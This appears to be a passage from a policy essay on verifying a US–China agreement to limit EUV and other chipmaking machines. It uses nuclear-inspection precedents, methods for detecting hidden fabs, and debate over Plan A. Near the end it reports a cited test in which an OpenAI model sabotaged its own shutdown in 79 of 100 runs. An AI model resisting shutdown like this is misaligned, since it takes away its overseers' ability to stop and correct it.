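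Germany remained weakly armed while inspectors were there and for several years afterwards, so this record is not the simple failure it is often taken to be. Destroying the machinery gave the Allies time, but they failed to respond when Germany began to rearm openly in 1935. An agreement on chipmaking machines would have the advantage that no ordinary workshop can substitute for an EUV machine, but designers could still move abroad, as Germany's did.

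### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Both had far broader powers than ordinary inspectors because Iraq had lost a war and remained under sanctions.

In Iraq, the IAEA supervised the destruction of about 1,900 pieces of equipment, 600 tonnes of special alloys and more than 50,000 square metres of factory space. UNSCOM destroyed over 38,000 chemical munitions and more than 400 pieces of equipment for making chemical weapons. Inspectors tagged many dual-purpose machine tools instead of destroying them, and installed more than 100 cameras. From 1996, both Iraq and its suppliers had to report sales of dual-purpose equipment.

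Iraq kept one weapons factory, Al Hakam, for nearly five years. Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at the plant, south-west of Baghdad, but claimed that it made animal feed. Inspectors visited in 1991 without discovering its purpose. The cover story failed in 1995, partly because suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. UNSCOM had the plant demolished in 1996. A country could similarly use a civilian product to disguise the purpose of a dual-purpose fab, so purchase records would again be one of the best ways to expose it.

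The most important lesson is that if a government scrapped its chipmaking machines without inspectors present, others might not believe it. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its own missiles and chemical and biological weapons, apparently to hide how much it had possessed. It admitted the destruction the following year. Inspectors then dug up fragments and tried to match them with incomplete Iraqi records, but they never accounted for everything. In 2003 the United States invaded, citing weapons that Iraq had failed to account for. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years before the invasion.

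Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the four-day bombing of Iraq in December 1998, as a precedent for acting against a violator. Inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years, so other governments lost their best source of information. After the 2003 invasion, the IAEA reported that high-precision equipment it had once monitored was disappearing from Iraqi sites, and that in some places whole buildings were gone. Tags and cameras had stopped protecting the equipment once no one was there to respond.

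### Destruction by force

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any member to take "protective actions" against a country or group that is developing superintelligence or about to do so, even if the target does not belong to the agreement. The action must be necessary, proportionate and based on credible evidence. Except in emergencies, a member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force to disable hardware and facilities.

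The draft bars the attacker from annexing territory or trying to change the government, and requires it to minimise civilian harm where practical. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, then stop once the threat has ended. In return, other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression and not to retaliate.

A hidden fab might not clearly qualify as a target, because the article covers violations of the chip-production rules only when the activity is aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes that aim for unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits, but not for chip production. A government that discovered an undeclared EUV machine would therefore have to argue that the chips were meant for superintelligence.

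The safeguard against misuse is also weak for the two countries most able to act. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus. If the United States bombed a fab without good reason, the council could not censure it unless the United States agreed, and the same would be true of China.

Scher and colleagues make a fair argument for stating the threat openly. They think that a country tempted to build superintelligence must expect others to stop it, and that written limits make abuse less likely. But the promise not to retaliate is the least credible part of the draft. If American missiles hit a fab in Shanghai, China's leaders would have minutes or hours to decide whether a wider attack had begun, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Krueger, who also fears such a war, presents peaceful dismantling as the way to avoid it.

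Bombing might not destroy the machines. After a strong earthquake hit Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC reported no damage to any of its EUV machines. A direct hit would do more damage, but satellite images would not show whether the optics had survived under the rubble or been removed beforehand. Inspectors would need access to find out, and the bombed country would have little reason to grant it, as Iran has shown since 2025.

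In 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad, but Iraq still had its nuclear scientists, and the attack strengthened their mandate. Iraq responded by putting far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War.

The chip industry has many more experts than Iraq's nuclear programme did. Scher and colleagues count about a million employees at the most relevant hardware companies, including 44,000 at ASML, though they think only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. They suggest that governments could monitor the companies instead of individuals, because a small group could hardly build advanced chips alone. They also cite a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Funding similar jobs for lithography engineers would cost little compared with the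 machines.

Know-how fades if nobody uses it. Krueger notes that no single employee knows how to make TSMC's chips, only the company as a whole. The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads, which it stopped making around 1989. When it tried to start again in the 2000s, few of the experts remained and the records were incomplete. Engineers eventually relearned the process, but it took several years and tens of millions of dollars.

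## Finding undeclared machines and factories

Inspectors can seal, convert or destroy only the machines they know about. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything on the list is where the country says it is, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. If a country has 40 EUV machines and lists 38 of them, each with the right serial number and address, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

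The list's correctness is easier to check than its completeness because inspectors can use the list to decide where to look. To check completeness, they have to show that there are no unlisted machines anywhere in a large country. Random checks of the list don't help with this because they only cover listed machines.

Inspectors can estimate how complete a declaration is if they have a second source. Suppose they learn of 60 machines from old service invoices, and 57 of them appear in the declaration. If the invoices are a fair sample, the declaration covers about 95 percent of the country's machines. But a government that hides machines will try to remove them from the invoices too, so the true share is probably lower. The method works best with a foreign supplier's files, which the government cannot change.

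### What an undercount leaves behind

Suppose a country has 100 machines and hides 5 of them. If an agreement requires a 90 percent cut, the country gives up 90 percent of the 95 it declared and keeps 9.5. With the 5 hidden machines, it has 14.5 percent of its original stock, not 10 percent. If the agreement bans the machines completely, it still has 5 percent. The general formula is:

share left = (1 − cut) × (1 − hidden share) + hidden share

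| Hidden share | Left after a 50% cut | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 10.9% | 1% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 55% | 19% | 10% |

Hidden machines give a cheater a bigger relative advantage as the cuts get deeper. If two rivals each have 100 machines and one hides 5, a 50 percent cut to declared machines leaves the cheater with 52.5 and its honest rival with 50, a 5 percent advantage. A 90 percent cut leaves them with 14.5 and 10, a 45 percent advantage. After a total ban, the cheater has 5 and its rival has none. A government that worries mainly about falling behind its rival might therefore prefer a moderate cut. One that worries about the total amount of AI hardware should still prefer the ban, because a cheater can make fewer chips with 5 machines than with the 14.5 it would have after a 90 percent cut.

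Five percent of the world's 300 EUV machines would be 15. By Patel's ratio, that is enough to make the chips for more than four gigawatts of data centres a year. Five percent of the 343 immersion machines that Chinese-owned fabs imported from ASML would be 17, but these would make fewer and slower AI chips than the 15 EUV machines.

### Old purchases and used machines

The simplest way to hide a machine is to buy it before the agreement and leave it off the list. The owner could claim to have scrapped it or sold it abroad years ago. This would be a problem with China's immersion machines, because the figure of 343 includes some that owners have retired or moved out of the country. Inspectors would have to ask for evidence of what happened to each.

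Inspectors could use suppliers' sales records to work out the largest number of imported machines that could exist. They would need Nikon's records as well as ASML's, since ASML accounts for only about 90 percent of immersion shipments, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. Inspectors would start with much less certainty about chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 processors into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

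Used machines and parts are harder to track because they can pass through several dealers and countries. An agreement could require dealers to report every sale, but those reports would not cover parts sold before the agreement.

### Machines that China builds itself

Foreign sales records don't cover machines that a country makes at home. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a July 2026 Reuters report by Potkin, identified Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the company behind China's new immersion machines, based on one unnamed source. Corporate records showed that two state-owned shareholders had set up the company in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It had no website and had absorbed engineering teams from two better-known Chinese lithography firms.

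Aishengna had existed for nearly three years before it appeared in the news, and by then it had begun mass production, according to the source. The case shows that a state can set up a lithography manufacturer without attracting much public attention, although Aishengna did not have to disclose its work and foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier. The machines still need testing and remain far behind ASML's. JP Morgan analysts also pointed out that building a handful of machines is different from building ones that work reliably over thousands of wafers.

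An agreement would have to treat equipment makers such as Aishengna as declared sites, and inspectors would have to tag each machine before it left the assembly hall. If Aishengna built 20 machines in 2027 as planned, hiding one would make that year's count 5 percent too low.

China's EUV project is further from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, and its builders include former ASML engineers who reverse-engineered the company's machines, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. According to Particle.news' *China Assembles EUV Chipmaking Prototype in Shenzhen, Reuters Reports*, the team also used older ASML components from secondary markets, which is evidence that an agreement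 should cover components.

The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Asia Times reports that Beijing was aiming for chip production in 2028, though Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. In July 2026 Potkin still described the machine as years from production. Accounts also disagree about how complete it is. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* describes a basically working lithography system, while Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) describes only a light source and calls generating the light reliably a difficult first step. Trivium China's description is safer to use until the machine produces a working chip.

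The leak is somewhat encouraging for verification. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers on the project under strict secrecy, yet some of the people involved talked to reporters years before the machine could be useful. But outsiders did not learn of the prototype until months after its completion, and a leak about one laboratory does not rule out others.

### Other ways to print a chip

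Besides multi-patterning with DUV machines, a country could try methods that an agreement's list of machines might not include. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which stamps the pattern into the resist and, according to the company, can make lines 14 nm wide. It doesn't project an image of the circuit, so a definition based on wavelength and numerical aperture would not cover it. Chip companies have been slow to adopt the method, partly because dirt or wear on the stamp causes defects on wafer after wafer.

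Electron beams can draw very fine patterns without a mask, and mask makers already use them, but they are slow. Take a machine with many beams, a total current of one microampere and a resist that needs 30 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre. If the pattern covers half of a 707 cm² wafer, the time for one layer is

707 × 0.5 × 30 ÷ 1 ≈ 10,600 seconds

or nearly three hours. An EUV machine at Patel's working speed takes 48 seconds. If the electron-beam machine drew all 20 of the finest layers, it would finish about 130 wafers a year, and a country would need around 40 such machines to supply dies for 100,000 processors a year. This might be enough for a small military programme, but not for a competitive AI industry.

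Chinese scientists are also working on other ways to build EUV machines, according to Asia Times. Researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed producing the light with an electron storage ring more than 100 metres around. The ring would be easier to spot from above than one of ASML's machines, though it could supply light to several machines at once. An agreement that defined EUV machines by their wavelength would cover this design too.

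Research papers and patents would give early warning of new methods, at least until a government told its scientists to stop publishing. A halt in publication can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

### What a hidden fab would give away

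A machine is useful only in a working fab, which needs a building, electricity, water, materials and staff. At Patel's working speed, a small secret fab with one EUV machine would finish 29,600 wafers a year. If each wafer takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 10 cubic metres of water, the fab would draw about 10 megawatts and use about 800 cubic metres of water a day, roughly what 5,000 people use at home. Many ordinary factories use that much. A data centre with 100,000 processors would draw 200 megawatts, so electricity use is much more likely to reveal the data centre than the fab.

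Satellite images could show a fab's unusually thick foundations during construction, and later its gas tanks, water-treatment plant and large exhaust systems. These features would be suspicious only at sites where no fab had been declared. The best place to hide undeclared machines would therefore be inside a fab that makes permitted chips, where the owner could explain new equipment and higher electricity use as ordinary expansion. Inspectors would need access to fabs that officially make only older chips, as well as to advanced fabs.

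Inspectors would learn more from purchases. Japanese companies make most of the world's EUV photoresist, and two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks. Photoresist usually keeps for less than a year, so a secret fab would need regular deliveries. But the quantities are small. If each exposure uses 2 millilitres, 591,000 exposures a year would take about 1,200 litres, or six ordinary drums, which would fit in a van. Gases are less revealing because all fabs use large amounts of them. EUV machines need a steady flow of hydrogen, but a fab can make it on site.

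A small secret fab would be hard to detect from its emissions. Fabs release fluorinated gases, but hundreds of permitted fabs and display factories release the same ones, so a small secret fab would hardly affect the readings. Emissions have exposed a secret industry before, when atmospheric scientists found in 2018 that someone was again releasing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer and that countries had agreed to stop making by 2010. They later traced much of it to eastern China.

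The number of people involved may be the greatest risk for a secret project. If each of N workers independently has a chance p of informing outsiders in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 1,000 workers at a secret factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent a year. If each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, it is 10 percent a year, or 39 percent over five years. Nobody knows how likely a worker is to inform. The chance would be lower in a country that imprisons informants' relatives and higher if the agreement offered to resettle informants abroad. Recruitment is another sign of a secret factory, because few people have experience with EUV machines and their former colleagues may notice where they go.

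| Source of hidden machines | Most useful evidence | How a country might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases before the agreement | Suppliers' sales and service records | Claiming that it scrapped or exported the machine |
| Used machines and parts | Dealers' records; unexplained orders for optics | Buying through several companies and countries |
| Domestic production | Staff movements, state funding, leaks | Using only domestic suppliers and staff who cannot travel |
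| Other methods | Research papers, patents, unusual buildings | Choosing a machine that the agreement doesn't list |

Inspectors would use this evidence to choose sites for challenge inspections, since none of it proves a violation. Without the right to conduct those inspections, they could only report a suspicion.

### Undeclared nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors have also had trouble checking that countries' declarations are complete. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly visited declared buildings at Iraq's main nuclear site while secret work went on in others nearby. At the time, inspectors concentrated on checking the nuclear material that countries had declared.

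Inspections at a declared site revealed that North Korea's declaration was incomplete. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed what appeared to be hidden waste stores. The IAEA demanded access to the suspected stores in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

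Other discoveries depended on outsiders. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in August 2002. American, British and French intelligence agencies had been watching the underground plant at Fordow before their governments exposed it in September 2009. Iran had reported it to the IAEA a few days earlier. Israel found a reactor that Syria was building in the desert and bombed it in September 2007. The United States did not give the IAEA its evidence about the reactor until April 2008.

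In these three cases, outsiders found the plant before it had produced any nuclear material. They did less well in North Korea. In November 2010, the country showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which was larger and more modern than they expected. The record also leaves out any site that nobody has found.

Intelligence tips can be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and the agency soon found they were forged. Inspectors of fabs would have to be even more careful, because a chipmaker could gain from a false tip that shut down a competitor for a week. Governments may also hold back true tips to protect their sources.

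After its failures in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it has to report its exports of specialised equipment, as well as activities that don't involve nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can go to other places to resolve questions. They may take environmental samples, since uranium particles can stay on surfaces for years.

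More than 140 countries have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force. It prompted South Korea to admit to the agency in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. But the protocol is voluntary, and it does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

An agreement on chipmaking machines could copy most of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards. Manufacturers of optics, lasers and mask blanks would report what they made and who bought it, and inspectors could enter any building at a fab. Environmental sampling has no good equivalent, because a lithography machine leaves no lasting trace of what it has printed.

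South Africa shows that inspectors can check whether a declaration is complete when the government cooperates. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It gave inspectors years of production records and let them visit sites it had not declared. By 1993 the IAEA had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete, although it could not account for all the material from the old enrichment plant. Inspectors could use a chipmaker's records in the same way, but few governments are likely to be as open as South Africa, which had already given up its weapons.

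### Plan A and the missing chips

Plan A, the most detailed public proposal for a US–China agreement, focuses more on hidden chips than on hidden machines. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan through a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, which the project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could audit.

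*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, reports that the project team expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in very large data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help to find the rest. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, Rodriguez and Cox similarly say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

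Astral Codex Ten applies the missing 1.5 percent to China's chips, but a passage from the plan, quoted by a reader in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal. This 80 percent confidence interval covers only diversion that gives the United States no unambiguous evidence. If China had a tenth of the world's computing power, the top of the range would be 14 percent of its own computing power. The reader also gives the plan's median estimate, the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to 2025.

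The AI Futures Project thinks the agreement could survive a secret project. Such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, according to one of the replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. The AI Futures Project gives it less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. These are estimates from a model, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

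A reader of the project's blog fairly criticizes the argument that cheating would not be worth the trouble, since China would benefit from slowing the United States down even if its secret project did not win. However, the agreement would also slow China's public AI projects, and getting caught could end the agreement while the United States was still ahead.

Hidden machines would make the plan's problem worse over time, because a secret fab can replace secret chips as they wear out. By Patel's ratio, one EUV machine could supply about 140,000 processors a year. If each processor were equivalent to 2.3 H100s, roughly like Nvidia's B200, one machine could add the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in less than five years. China would probably have to use immersion machines instead, and would need many more of them.

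Astral Codex Ten calls control over new chips easy because only a few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. That is reasonable for known factories, but an agreement lasting until 2040 would also have to deal with Chinese EUV machines that might be working by 2030.

Plan A would also let computing power grow while limiting what researchers may do with it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports AI researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that this builds up "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn all those chips to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's proponents themselves put the chance of the agreement failing or being badly weakened within a decade at about 48 percent. That probability makes Davidson's criticism a strong argument for limiting chip production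 too. Plan A's proponents are open to a version that relies mainly on limits to computing power, and say it would be easier to enforce.

### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject this whole approach. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to join an agreement only if it plans to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies did. They also say that China is behind in AI models and hardware, so slowing everyone else would help it catch up.

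The paper argues that inspectors cannot count AI as they would missiles. One model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, and inspectors would see no change in the equipment. The paper contends that computing time, trained models and engineers are what matter, and that inspectors cannot usefully cap any of them. According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of the authors.

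They also point out that the Allies knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it, and that the Soviet Union had a poor record of complying with arms-control treaties. They add that an honest party stops learning about the weapons it has agreed to limit, while a cheater continues to learn. They want the United States and its allies to keep the technology from China by controlling exports of chips, machines, software and expertise, and cite estimates that the West could keep control of these critical supplies for five to ten years.

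The argument about inspection is convincing for software but much weaker for machines. Dodge and Hochberg list lithography machines among the industrial bottlenecks that could slow a rival. Their evidence that enforcement can be evaded concerns chips and cloud services. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through the cloud. Such evasion would also undermine the export controls they recommend.

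The best argument for export controls is that they do not require anyone to believe China's declarations. The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a machine without inspecting any Chinese fabs, and this has worked for EUV machines. But export controls give other governments no right to count the machines that Aishengna builds or to visit the laboratory in Shenzhen. If China can replace Western equipment within ten years, those governments would know less about its production under export controls than under an agreement with inspections.

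Supporters of an agreement start from the same distrust. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their draft because the parties do not trust each other. Astral Codex Ten agrees that China is losing the race, but treats this as a reason for China to accept a deal, since an enforced tie would be better than defeat. Whether the United States should accept a tie depends largely on how dangerous the race is. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, yet they conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible, without explaining how speed would make such systems safer.

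Some proposals fall in between. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments exchange technical advice on shared risks, without negotiating an arms-control deal or discussing export controls. The think tank IFP would also use the talks to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would not commit either government to a treaty, and could test Dodge and Hochberg's claim that verification is almost impossible.

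### States outside the agreement

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out many of the most important countries. Companies also run EUV machines in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Ireland, and the most important suppliers are Dutch, German and Japanese. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement under Plan A would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, and each country would regulate its own companies.

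Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as observers with little real say, who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. It says including them is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. This view underestimates the Netherlands in particular, since an uncooperative Dutch government could let ASML equip a new fab anywhere.

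Countries with no such suppliers would be easier to deal with because they would have to buy their machines from members. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries a reason to join by banning members from selling certain chemicals to non-members, and only four countries remain outside it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all built nuclear weapons. The Khan network then sold Pakistani centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran, which were both members. A country that built its own lithography machines outside an AI agreement could likewise supply secret fabs in member countries.

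A member could also place a secret fab in a country outside the agreement, where inspectors would have no right of entry. Supplier countries could reduce this risk by making inspections a condition of each sale. India and Pakistan have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects some of their reactors because foreign suppliers insisted on it. ASML's contracts could require the buyer to admit inspectors for as long as the machine existed, and to return the machine before leaving the arrangement. If the buyer later refused to do either, ASML could stop supplying parts and service.
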